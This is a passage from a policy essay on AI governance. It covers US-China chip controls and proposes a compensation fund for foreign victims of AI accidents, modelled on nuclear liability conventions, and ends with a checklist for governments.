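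Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The new limits might still make the world safer if they lengthen the American lead proportionally more than they raise hostility. But they are nearly the opposite of Osgood's advice to begin with a small concession.

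McGuire said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. The promise about military decisions went a little further, so he may have been slightly too pessimistic. But Bessent correctly said that the promise had nothing to do with the competition over AI. The two governments have begun to manage the accidents that a race might cause, but they have published no limit on the race itself.

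### Paying victims in other countries

Nuclear power has some of the best-developed rules for paying foreign victims of an accident. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) considers what AI policymakers could learn from these rules, and from schemes for vaccine injuries and financial crises, but doesn't propose a particular fund.

Under the nuclear conventions, the company that runs a reactor has to pay for an accident even if it took every precaution. Victims claim against that company alone, so they don't have to work out whether the operator, the builder or the supplier was to blame for a faulty valve. Lawyers call this channelling. The operator must carry insurance, and governments help pay if the insurance falls short.

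Suppose an accident in a country covered by the 1960 Paris Convention causes €2 billion of damage. Under the convention's current minimums, private insurance pays the first €700 million, national cover pays the next €500 million and the member countries together pay another €300 million. That leaves €500 million that nobody has promised to pay. A real disaster could cause far more damage, since compensation for the Fukushima accident has run to tens of billions of dollars.

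Channelling is harder for AI. In an example from Tran, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American model that anyone can download, and the chatbot gives patients bad advice. The local company may be too small to pay for the harm, and the American developer, which could pay, may not know the chatbot exists. A fund could make frontier developers responsible for a few dangers they can test for in advance, such as a model's ability to break into computers, and leave bad medical advice to ordinary law.

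An AI fund also needs the United States and China as members, because the most dangerous accidents are most likely to start there. Nuclear compensation has had similar gaps in membership. China belongs to neither of the two main nuclear conventions, and until the late 1980s the conventions worked separately, so victims in a country that had joined one had no automatic claim after an accident in a country that had joined the other.

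Tran worries mainly that public money would let companies keep the profits while taxpayers covered the losses, which could make the companies careless. Tran finds a government guarantee easier to justify if the government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. A government that has offered developers land, loans and quicker permits plausibly fits that description. Policies that accelerate AI development therefore strengthen the case for making a government pay into a fund.

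But a compensation scheme can speed up an industry. American companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors in the 1950s because one accident could have ruined them. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to buy up to about $65 million of private insurance, had the government cover damage above that, and capped the total that victims could claim. The act protected the public, but it also made reactors a much safer investment. A similar cap on AI developers' liability would make investors less afraid of a disaster and weaken developers' incentive to prevent one.

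A better AI fund would guarantee payment to victims without limiting what a careless developer owes. Suppose an American model shuts down hospitals across Peru and does $5 billion of damage. The developer's insurer might pay the first $1 billion, a pool funded by all frontier developers the next $2 billion, and the US government the rest. Peruvian victims would apply to one office and have to show that the AI system caused their losses, but not that anyone was careless. International schemes for people injured by Covid-19 vaccines also paid without proof of fault, including in countries with weak courts.

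If an investigation then found that the developer had skipped its tests, the government and the pool could make it repay them. Developers with better safety records could pay less into the pool. The government's share should grow with the damage, because fixing the sum in advance would repeat the mistake of the Marshall Islands settlement.

Proving that an AI system caused the loss would be easy in the Peruvian case and much harder for slow harms. The Paris Convention generally gives people ten years to claim for property damage and now gives them thirty for injuries, since cancers can take decades to appear. But a longer deadline won't help someone who can't show which of a dozen chatbots misled them. A fund also can't pay anyone after human extinction, so a government can't use one to make up for risking everyone's lives.

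### A checklist

A government has to pass only the tests that apply to what it did. For example, if its only fault was failing to regulate, it doesn't have to loosen its chip controls.

1. Has it changed the policy that added danger, or published good evidence that the policy does more good than harm?
2. Does the law make developers test their models and report accidents, and can someone they didn't choose check?
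3. Has it offered its rival a specific step that the rival can verify, and left time for an answer?
4. Is its safety money paying for work that developers wouldn't have done anyway?
5. Could a victim in Peru or Bolivia get paid without suing in its courts?
6. Do countries that face the danger without much of the profit get a say in safety talks and a share of the benefits?
7. Would these measures survive the next election?
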